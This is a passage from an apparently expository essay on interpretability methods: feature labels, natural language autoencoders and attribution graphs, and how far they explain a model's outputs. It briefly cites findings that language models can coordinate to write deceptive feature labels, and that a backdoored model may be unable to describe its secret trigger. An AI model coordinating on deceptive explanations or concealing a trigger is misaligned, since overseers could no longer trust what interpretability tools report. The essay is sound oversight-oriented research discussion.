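| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Also active on exposure in photography |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
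| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Active on more than 96% of all tokens |

In the steering experiment for the layer 29 feature, the model completed a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. It normally wrote "coffin", but it wrote "casket" when the feature was suppressed. The feature behaves consistently, and a better label would mention the letters.

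Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Layer 18 has five features with coffee in their labels. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fit its label better than the other four labels, such as "WiFi" for "references to cafés and coffee culture". The feature with the matching label scored highest for only two of the five groups of terms. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but were active on different words and had different effects when steered.

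These are selected examples. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so we can't tell from their study what share of labels are wrong. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use the method where safety depends on it. Their concern seems justified for anyone who relies on a particular label without testing it.

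An ordinary score might not have exposed the flaw in the coffee label. Suppose a researcher tests the label on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that don't, and five of the activating passages are about coffins. A scorer that takes the label literally rejects those five and gets the rest right, so the score is (45/50 + 50/50)/2 = 0.95. Someone who saw only this score would think the label was excellent. In the company's case, the passages the label misses could be emails from a group of customers whose emails the model treats differently.

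### One black box describing another

The case for relocation is that the company relies on one opaque model to describe what another is doing. The explainer may be larger than the model it describes. Kim and colleagues, for instance, used a Llama model with 70 billion weights to label features of a Gemma model with 9 billion. Nobody can explain in detail why an explainer writes "coffee" and not "words containing coff". If a conclusion about the model being described depends on that choice, the opacity has moved to the explainer.

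Adding a scorer doesn't obviously help, because the scorer is opaque too. Kim and colleagues call the arrangement a self-referential loop. In their study, the same Llama model wrote some of the labels and scored all of them, and they admit it may have favoured its own labels. If an explainer and a scorer use words in the same slightly unusual way, a label could help the scorer make good predictions and still mislead a human reader. Kim and colleagues also cite a finding that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels.

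However, a label is a claim that people can test without knowing how the explainer arrived at it, just as police can check an anonymous tip about a stolen car's location without identifying the caller. The test compares the scorer's predictions with the feature's actual strengths, which come from the model and the dictionary rather than the explainer.

The scorer is part of the test, but we don't need to know how it works either. If a scorer ignored the labels, or relied on a shortcut like the middle token, it would do just as well with labels from other features. The gap between 0.331 and 0.013 in Chen's experiment must therefore come from the content of the labels. Human readers can also replace the scorer, which removes the worry that the two models share a private way of using words.

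This reply answers the general argument, but the comparison with shuffled labels only shows that a label is informative. "References to coffee" would easily beat a random label for the "coff" feature. To find out whether a label is right in the respect that matters, people need test passages on which it and its rivals lead to different predictions.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test that partly does this. Two language models from different companies wrote labels, and each tested the other's labels on articles that neither had used to write them. The test included passages on which the labelled feature was inactive but a feature with a similar direction was active. Such passages could reveal the flaw in the "drinks" label. A coffee feature is active on the word "coffee" alone but the drinks feature isn't, so a scorer that relied on the label would wrongly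 predict activity there.

Kim and colleagues instead compare labels from three explainers and treat agreement as a sign of reliability, as social scientists do when several people code the same interviews. They acknowledge that the explainers may share biases. For example, three models that read fifty passages about coffee and five about coffins might well all write "coffee" and miss the coffins. So people also inspect selected features, and a simple classifier extends their judgments to the rest of the dictionary's 16,384 features. Readers therefore also depend on the classifier for features that nobody inspected.

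Using an opaque model to label features therefore relocates opacity only for people who use the labels without testing them, or who test them on passages that can't reveal the mistakes they care about. The company can avoid this for the label "sounds angry" by testing it on delighted emails full of exclamation marks.

### Descriptions without a dictionary

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a feature's direction into a language model and train the model to write a label for it without using passages. Readers can no longer inspect the evidence behind the label, but they can still test the label on new passages.

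A *natural language autoencoder* turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, then turns the text back into an activation. A sparse autoencoder would instead turn the activation into a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and Anthropic has since used them in audits of its models.

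It consists of two language models, which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in a place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and produces an activation. If the verbaliser V turns activation a into text V(a), and the reconstructor R turns that text into R(V(a)), training tries to lower

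loss = |a − R(V(a))|²

averaged over many activations. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write those from which the reconstructor came closest to the original.

Plain copies of the model can't do this at first because they have never received an activation in place of a word, so the verbaliser writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a *warm start*. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. The pair explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this stage, and 60% to 80% after the main training.

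Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or true. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The warm start, together with a penalty for drifting away from its style, keeps the descriptions in ordinary English. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a code shared by the two models.

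### Inventing the details

The descriptions often include invented details, which researchers call *confabulation*. For a text on Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included the false claim that the text mentioned a chronicle called the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that even the false claims were usually related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The team recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and not relying on individual statements.

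*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. An unsupported claim may still be true of the model, which may be representing something the text doesn't state, such as a prediction of how a sentence will end. But some claims were plainly wrong. For example, one text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names.

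A reader can still learn a lot from these descriptions, even though most of their specific claims have no support. Another language model, given only the description, could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. It also correctly answered between 79% and 86% of questions about properties such as topic and tense.

More training doesn't solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The training loss may reward a false name if it moves the reconstruction in the right direction, and can fail to reward a true statement. To illustrate this, Lek and colleagues consider four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A description that rules out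 the last two is informative. But the lowest expected loss for a reconstruction of length 1 is

2 − 2|m|

where m is the average of the activations that remain possible. That average is (0, 0) both with and without the description, so the loss is 2 in either case and the description earns nothing.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more direct test on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The researchers replaced Claude's summaries in the warm start with implausible statements and then trained the autoencoder as usual. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as the normal version, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee plausible text, at least for this model.

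### Picking out a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation without correctly describing what that activation does. For example, "the Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both pick out Texas, but only the second helps explain how a model got from Dallas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

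In their main example, a description contains two claims, that a state is active on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of "sorry". If so, we could replace the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction would become less accurate only to the extent that the new words affected it. Its accuracy doesn't depend on which account of the model's purpose is true.

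A result by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, fits this diagnosis. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle from activation to text and back was working, not that the descriptions were good.

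Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence, because they also changed the model's activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the verbaliser's text at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that point. About half the time, the model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that offered a reward for even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often.

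These experiments test the descriptions in a way that reconstruction can't. Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiments connect the state to the model's choice, but deny that they establish what kind of state it is. It could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the same edit might have the same effect in each case. That objection is fair for the second experiment, but for the couplet, the evidence supports the modest claim that a representation of the rhyme was already influencing the next line.

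Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked whether the descriptions reveal anything that people couldn't learn more simply. They had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. So the activations contained information that the model didn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did even better when it read only the essays.

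The results were less encouraging for questions about what the model would have done. Understanding why an outcome arose requires answering such questions. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and used the descriptions to judge whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the method made these judgments more accurate. They also cite a study in which Karvonen and colleagues tried to predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Natural language autoencoders and several other tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript.

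Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in the descriptions by having another language model reward true claims and penalise false ones for a short period at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judging model could only check claims against the source text, however, so its judgements give no direct reason to trust claims about the reasoning of the model under study.

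### What readers must take on trust

The two methods differ in how much of this trust readers can replace with tests.

| | Labelled feature | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What the words describe | One direction, wherever it is active | One activation, at one token |
| Link between words and activation | A simple formula gives the feature's strength, and a label goes with the feature | A full language model writes new text each time |
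| Tests open to readers | Predict activity on new passages, or alter the feature | Compare claims with the source text, or edit the text and steer |
| Hardest part to check | Inputs and effects that nobody tested | Claims about the model's reasoning |

The difference in the first row matters most. A label applies to every input, so people can test it on thousands of new passages and then reuse it, whereas a verbaliser's description applies to a single activation, and the next token gets a different one. A good record on other activations shows that the verbaliser is often right, but verbalisers confabulate too much for that record to establish whether a particular claim is true.

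Mistakes are also harder to trace in the verbaliser's descriptions than in feature labels. Anyone can look up the passages on which a feature is active and see that they include coffins, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can determine which part of an activation led the verbaliser to write a given phrase. The verbaliser might also infer things that the activation doesn't contain, since it is a complete language model and can guess which things usually occur together.

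Natural language autoencoders fit the definition of relocation almost perfectly when no one has independently tested their claims about a model's reasoning. The verbaliser has the same architecture as the model under study, so it is about as hard to understand, and the conclusion depends on it just as much. Anthropic recommends treating the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other methods, which avoids this problem. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice works best where it is least needed. People can test a hypothesis about a rhyme, but there may be no independent evidence for testing one about a hidden aim in a commercial model.

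### Do human words fit?

A label can fail because the explainer missed a pattern or because no short phrase fits it. The "coff" feature is an example of the first, since the short phrase "words containing coff" describes it. Kim and colleagues call this failure *missed syntax*. They use *missed context* for labels that leave out a shared topic or setting, and *noisy activation* for features whose passages have no coherent pattern. But people who find no pattern can't easily tell whether there is none or whether they lack a concept for it. Ronge and colleagues cite Freiesleben's view that neural networks learn both human and non-human concepts, and say it is an open question whether people could understand the non-human ones.

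Free text can convey more than a label, but it may still not capture everything in an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some of the information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model trained to misbehave when it encounters a secret trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, although other methods can detect it.

A label that seems to fit a feature still needs something to make it correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes a representation's *vehicle*, such as a direction in the activations, from its *content*, which is what it represents. Philosophers disagree about what gives a vehicle its content, for example what makes a representation stand for cats and not for cat-shaped things. The candidates include its causes, its effects and its relations to other representations. If a collection of texts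 never mentioned coffins, "coffee" and "coff" might fit the layer 29 feature equally well, and no test on those texts could distinguish them. A label based on passages alone meets at most the first of Freiesleben's two requirements, that the part of the model is active on instances of the concept. The second is that changing that part changes the role the concept plays in the model's predictions.

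Single-word labels also leave out distinctions that matter for oversight. Williams and colleagues distinguish representing Paris from representing that Paris is the capital of France, and believing something from intending to bring it about. Anthropic researchers quoted by Ronge and colleagues found that features with labels about discrimination could affect outputs on that subject without predictably making them more or less discriminatory. Similarly, the label "sounds angry" leaves open whether the sorting model is representing a customer's anger, predicting that the next sentence will be angry, or about to write an angry reply.

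## Do features explain how an output arose?

Even if a feature is correctly labeled "sounds angry", the label doesn't show how the sorting model uses that feature. To explain why the model forwarded an email, the company also needs to know which features activated others and how those led to the output. Researchers use attribution graphs to work this out, one prompt at a time.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

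In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to trace influence between features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

They start by making a rough copy of the model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP layers and imitates them using features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features. For an 18-layer research model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's in only half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence.

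They then correct the copy for the prompt they want to study by recording the transcoder's error at every layer and token and adding it back as a fixed quantity. They also freeze attention, so that information moves between tokens exactly as it did in the original run. The corrected copy has the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. The correction would produce this match however bad the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence that the copy works in the same way as the original.

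With attention frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the errors. Feature i contributes

s_i × w_ij

to feature j, where s_i is the strength of feature i and w_ij adds up all the routes from i to j that don't pass through another feature. These contributions are the connections in the graph.

The company couldn't tell from its log whether the rule for forwarding an email was 2r + 3a > 4 or 5r > 4, where r is the strength of "asks for a refund" and a is the strength of "sounds angry". Suppose a later feature, "needs a human reply", becomes active when its input exceeds 4. For the angry refund email, r and a are both 1. The same features are active under either rule, but the graphs differ. In the first rule's graph, the refund request contributes 2 and the anger contributes 3. In the second's, the refund request contributes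 5 and the anger contributes nothing.

A real graph is too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues therefore *prune* it by estimating how much each feature influences the output. They ignore the signs of the contributions and divide each one by the total entering the same feature. Under the first rule, anger supplies 3/5 of the input to "needs a human reply". If that feature supplies half the input to the output, the influence of anger along this path is 3/5 × 1/2 = 0.3. If A is the table of all these shares and I is the identity matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

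B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Default pruning keeps the features, words and errors that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This leaves roughly a tenth of the graph's items and a five-hundredth of its connections, but many pruned graphs still have hundreds of items.

People then label the remaining features and group those that do the same job on this prompt. In one prompt, the model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three features were active on the word "Digital". Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the task, so the researchers grouped the three features into one *supernode*. They found no automatic method that could make all the groupings they needed, though *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed an automatic method to reduce the work. Pafla, Larson and colleagues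 (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, object that people supply the categories at this stage and may later mistake them for the model's own.

The finished graph describes the corrected copy, so the last step is to change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. It might also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

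In the graph, features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to activate "say Austin". Other connections ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

To test the longer route, the researchers suppressed each group of features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model no longer answered with a capital. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt to find the features for California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

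This is good evidence for the middle step. If the Texas features had been a by-product of reading the word "Dallas", with no effect on the answer, swapping them for California's would not have produced California's capital. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

But part of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. Ameisen and colleagues note that a feature's direct effect on another is almost certain to match the graph, because the experimenters keep attention frozen and the rest is fixed arithmetic. Only the later effects and the output test the graph. To change the output, the experimenters often had to push features far below zero or well above their usual strength, so the experiment shows that the Texas step can control the answer, but not how much the answer normally depends on it rather than on the direct route.

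### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Pafla and colleagues put the figure at 35%, but the original paper is the better authority. The original estimate is rough and based on the researchers' own satisfaction, and their published examples are successes.

Some failures come from the errors that the researchers add back. In the graph, an error contributes to later features, but nothing contributes to it, so influence can't be traced back past it. For one prompt, which the model completed with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues could trace about 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware by scrambling its spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled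 words was error, so the researchers couldn't find out what led to the refusal.

Frozen attention causes a different problem. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter B in the list of options. The graph left out how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that knowledge changed where attention took information from. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later presented a way to explain attention through features and add the results to the graphs. But attention between two tokens depends on pairs of features, one from each token, so 200 active features on each token make 40,000 pairs to consider.

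The graphs also show only active features, although an output may depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and are suppressed by features for familiar names. To explain why the model made up an answer about someone, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues identified the relevant features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. But researchers can add inactive features to the graph of a single prompt only if they already suspect which ones matter.

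Finally, each graph is valid for only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found that each feature promoting that word was active on only some of them. A clear graph for one prompt may therefore not describe how the model reaches the same word in the others.

### Two features for green

Changing a feature and watching the output is the most direct evidence of what the feature does. It can also show that two features with nearly the same description have different effects. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported an example using the prompt "What is the color of grass?". Two features were active on the word "green", were most active on similar passages and directly promoted similar words. The model answered "Red" when the researchers suppressed one feature, but still answered "Green" when they suppressed the other.

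The two features had different effects because they affect different later features. The one that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for the codes that represent colours on web pages. The researchers therefore predicted that this second feature would affect the answer to a question about the code for green. When they suppressed it, the model gave the code for blue instead.

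To find such connections, they could not simply look up the weights between features. Among millions of features, many have large weights between them by chance, even though they are never active together. They therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of joint activity:

connection from i to j = w_ij × average(s_i s_j) / average(s_j)

Here w_ij includes only the direct route, which is the same for every prompt. If the two features are never active together, the result is zero.

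They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to change the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
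| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Passages and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the passages, which are the usual basis for labels, Opus did little better than chance. This shows that someone who chooses among similar features by their labels may well choose the wrong one. It doesn't show that labels are generally useless for predicting effects, since the cases were deliberately hard and there were only ten groups. The connections helped, but the ranking was still far from perfect.

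Even when changing a feature clearly affects the output, the feature's role in producing that output may remain unclear. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, and illustrate the difference with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, because the sudden change also disturbs other circuits, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. In language models, later components can partly compensate for attention heads that researchers have removed, so a feature may matter even if suppressing it changes nothing.

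### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Position: Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's insides by the evidence they need. It uses a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at the next.

| Level | A claim about the sorting model |
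|---|---|
| Associational | The model forwards more of the emails on which "sounds angry" is active |
| Interventional | Switching the feature off changes how many emails the model forwards |
| Counterfactual | The model would have left *this* email in the queue if the feature had been off |

Joshi and colleagues place feature dictionaries and their labels at the associational level. A good label predicts where a feature is active, but something else might cause both the activity and the output. They place research on circuits (groups of connected components) at the interventional level, because researchers usually remove some components and measure what happens on a set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues think researchers often claim more than these results establish.

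A feature can change individual outputs even when its average effect is zero. Suppose the model forwards 50 of 100 emails. With the "sounds angry" feature switched off, it leaves 10 of those 50 in the queue and forwards 10 others. The number of forwarded emails is still 50, so the average effect is zero, but 20 customers get a different outcome. A customer who asks for an explanation wants to know whether switching off the feature would have changed what happened to their own email.

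Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data, which seems too pessimistic for claims about switching off a feature. A doctor can't treat the same patient again with everything else unchanged, but the company can run the same email through the same model again with only that feature off. This shows what would have happened without the feature, though not what would have happened if the customer had been calm. A calm email might change many other features, or the feature might stand for something other than anger. To draw a conclusion about the customer, the company has to assume that the label is right and that nothing else relevant would have changed.

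### What if the customer had been calm?

On the account that Beisbart takes from Hills, people understand why an output arose only if they can draw conclusions about similar cases. An attribution graph lets them draw some of these conclusions without running the network again. Under the rule that counts anger, the input to "needs a human reply" is 5. If the anger had been half as strong, the input would have been 3.5, below the threshold of 4, and the feature would have been inactive. Anyone who has the graph and the threshold can work this out by hand.

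The calculation is exact for the corrected copy as long as nothing else changes, but the original model may behave differently. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in both, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with an overlap of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The differences grew from layer to layer. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of removing the first feature. A reader can therefore often predict which features will change, but is likely to misjudge some of the sizes of those changes and some effects many layers later.

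An experiment on addition shows that such predictions can hold in one case and fail in a similar one. For 36 + 59, the graph had one route that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When asked how it got the answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1, so the graph revealed something that the model's own account did not. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size and has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

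Predictions about different prompts are even riskier. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a graph for the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 has to complete with a later year. One of the most influential features promoted large numbers, so it looked like part of a general rule for choosing a later year. But Goodfire's researchers varied the starting year and found that the feature could promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another important feature contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. They needed about a hundred further prompts to discover this.

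Those further runs take only seconds, so it would be odd not to count them towards understanding. But the company can edit and resubmit an email without a graph, so the graph adds something only if it helps people choose better experiments or predict their results.

By this standard, the Dallas graph added something, because swapping Texas for California inside the model requires knowing which of 30 million features to change. Lindsey and colleagues believe many of the mechanisms they found would have been hard to guess in advance, though they made no blind comparison. But for the company's question about tone, editing a hundred emails may be more informative than studying one graph, which takes even an experienced researcher an hour or two.

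### One prompt or the whole model

Philosophers disagree about whether explanations of single cases can add up to an understanding of a system. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that they can't. Much research on explaining AI develops separate methods for separate purposes, such as listing the factors that mattered most for a decision or finding what an applicant would have to change to get a loan. Kästner and Crook accept that these methods are useful, but say the methods don't explain how the system works as a whole or how it will behave in new situations. People who want a safe system usually can't test every input, so they need to know how its parts work together. Kästner and Crook recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms, by identifying parts, working out what each one does and testing this by experiment.

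One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important parts of the image would highlight the label, but would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied CLIP's internal workings found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. From this, people can predict that other written labels will fool the model too.

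The example supports their claim that knowledge of internal organisation can carry over to new cases. It doesn't show that people need to understand the whole model, since a single fact about some neurons was enough to predict a class of mistakes. Attribution graphs are also closer to the piecemeal methods than the argument suggests, because each one explains a single output. Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs fall short of the ideal, which would be a description whose parts and connections are valid everywhere.

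They came closest to that ideal with addition. By running all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, they could see exactly when each feature was active and how the features fitted together across the whole task. When they had relied on ordinary text instead, they had mislabelled several features, for example taking the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to be one for sums that end in 5. There is no such complete list of emails to a company, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to notice.

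### Omissions that nobody chose

An explanation can also be useful *because* it is incomplete. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends methods such as LIME, which explain a complicated model by building a simpler one. Critics object that the simpler model computes its answers differently and sometimes gives different answers, so it offers only a rationalisation. Fleisher replies that scientists routinely use models that misrepresent their subject. Physicists, for example, learn about real gases by treating molecules as points that take up no space. If an idealised model of a gas can provide understanding, so can an idealised model of a neural network, even if it is not fully accurate and uses a different algorithm.

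This is a good defence of frozen attention. Ameisen and colleagues chose to leave out how attention patterns arise, and they explain when this matters. A reader who knows this can trust the graph for Dallas more than the one for the multiple-choice question, just as a physicist knows not to ignore the size of molecules in a highly compressed gas.

Other omissions result from the transcoder's training. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates one in a tiny network with hand-set weights. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1. It computes whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second layer combines them.

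A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output of both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final result directly. A graph based on this transcoder would have no connection from the comparisons to the final answer. Its reader would expect the answer to stay the same if the results of the comparisons were erased, even though the real network's answer depends on them.

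The training loss encourages this shortcut because it penalises each feature roughly according to the Euclidean length of its outputs to all layers, combined into a single vector. Suppose a transcoder has to write one unit to each of two layers. Two separate features incur a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, but a single feature that writes to both incurs only √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. Training therefore favours features that act early and skip the steps in between.

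The evidence that this happens in language models is indirect. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders showed no such difference. In graphs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from features in the first two layers, whereas with ordinary transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

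In the Dallas example, a bias towards skipping steps can't explain why the graph included Texas, so the graph is still evidence for the two-step route. But the direct connections from Dallas to Austin might be a real shortcut in the model or a product of the transcoder, and the California swap doesn't show which.

Fleisher's argument doesn't cover such omissions, at least until someone finds them. It shows that an inaccurate model can give understanding, not that any particular inaccuracy is harmless. A physicist who ignores the size of molecules can say when this will cause errors, but someone who doesn't know that a step is missing from the graph can't say which conclusions drawn from it will be wrong. If people want to know which factors affected a decision, it may not matter that the simpler model uses a different algorithm. But it does matter if they want to know whether the original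 model worked through a calculation or recalled the answer, because that is a question about its algorithm.

Once researchers have found an omission and learned when it matters, they can treat it like any other idealisation. For example, they could build a second graph with ordinary transcoders and check whether the missing steps appear.

### Models that are simpler to begin with

Researchers can avoid the copy by training a model that is simple enough to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Dictionary methods produce a description in which few features are active at once, whereas this approach forces most of the model's own weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

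They trained small models of this kind on computer code and removed everything a given task didn't need. One task was to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the part that remained, one neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double ones, and an attention step copied the type to the end of the text. The model could do the task with this part alone and failed without it.

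These connections belong to the model itself, so the analysis doesn't have to add back transcoder errors or rely on an imitation of the model that might skip a step. People still have to label the neurons and check the labels, and a part of the model that explains its behaviour on a few chosen tasks may not explain its behaviour on others.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they are less capable than ordinary models for the same amount of computing. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models that performed equally well. The team also had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas large commercial models have many billions. And an interpretable new model doesn't explain the model a company already uses. The team reported early attempts to connect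 sparse models to existing ones, but anyone who relies on such a connection again has to show that the two models take the same steps.

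## Can anyone survey millions of features?

An attribution graph shows only the features that influenced one output, but some questions concern the whole model. If the company wants to know whether its sorting model represents customers' nationality anywhere, graphs for a hundred emails won't answer the question, because the graph for the next email might be different. The company could instead try to read the entire dictionary of features. Philosophers debated a similar problem around 1980, after mathematicians had accepted a proof that none of them could read in full.

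### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border share a colour. There are infinitely many maps, so a key step was to reduce the problem to a finite set of cases, as Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* explains. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the proof in 1976. Womack's *The Crucial Role of Proof* (1993) describes how it works. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. Appel and Haken proved that it would have to contain at least one of 1,478 arrangements of countries. They then showed that none of these arrangements can occur in it, so no such map exists.

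Appel and Haken estimated that a person could check the argument behind their list of arrangements in a month or two. But a computer took more than 1,200 hours to rule out the arrangements, one of which had 199,291 possible colourings. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier sees "a hint of defeat" in their triumph because they had a computer do the proof for them.

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour proof changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". He held that proofs are convincing, surveyable and translatable into a formal logical system. Beisbart quotes Tymoczko's definition of a surveyable proof as one that mathematicians can definitively check, and takes this to mean checking by hand. Tymoczko thought the four-colour proof was convincing and could be formalized, but was not surveyable. He concluded that mathematicians know the theorem partly from experience, since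 their confidence depends on evidence that the computer and its program worked.

Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary mathematical genius on Mars. Simon sometimes justifies a step by saying he has verified a proof that is too long to write down. Other Martians trust him because of his record, so they write "Simon says" in their own proofs.

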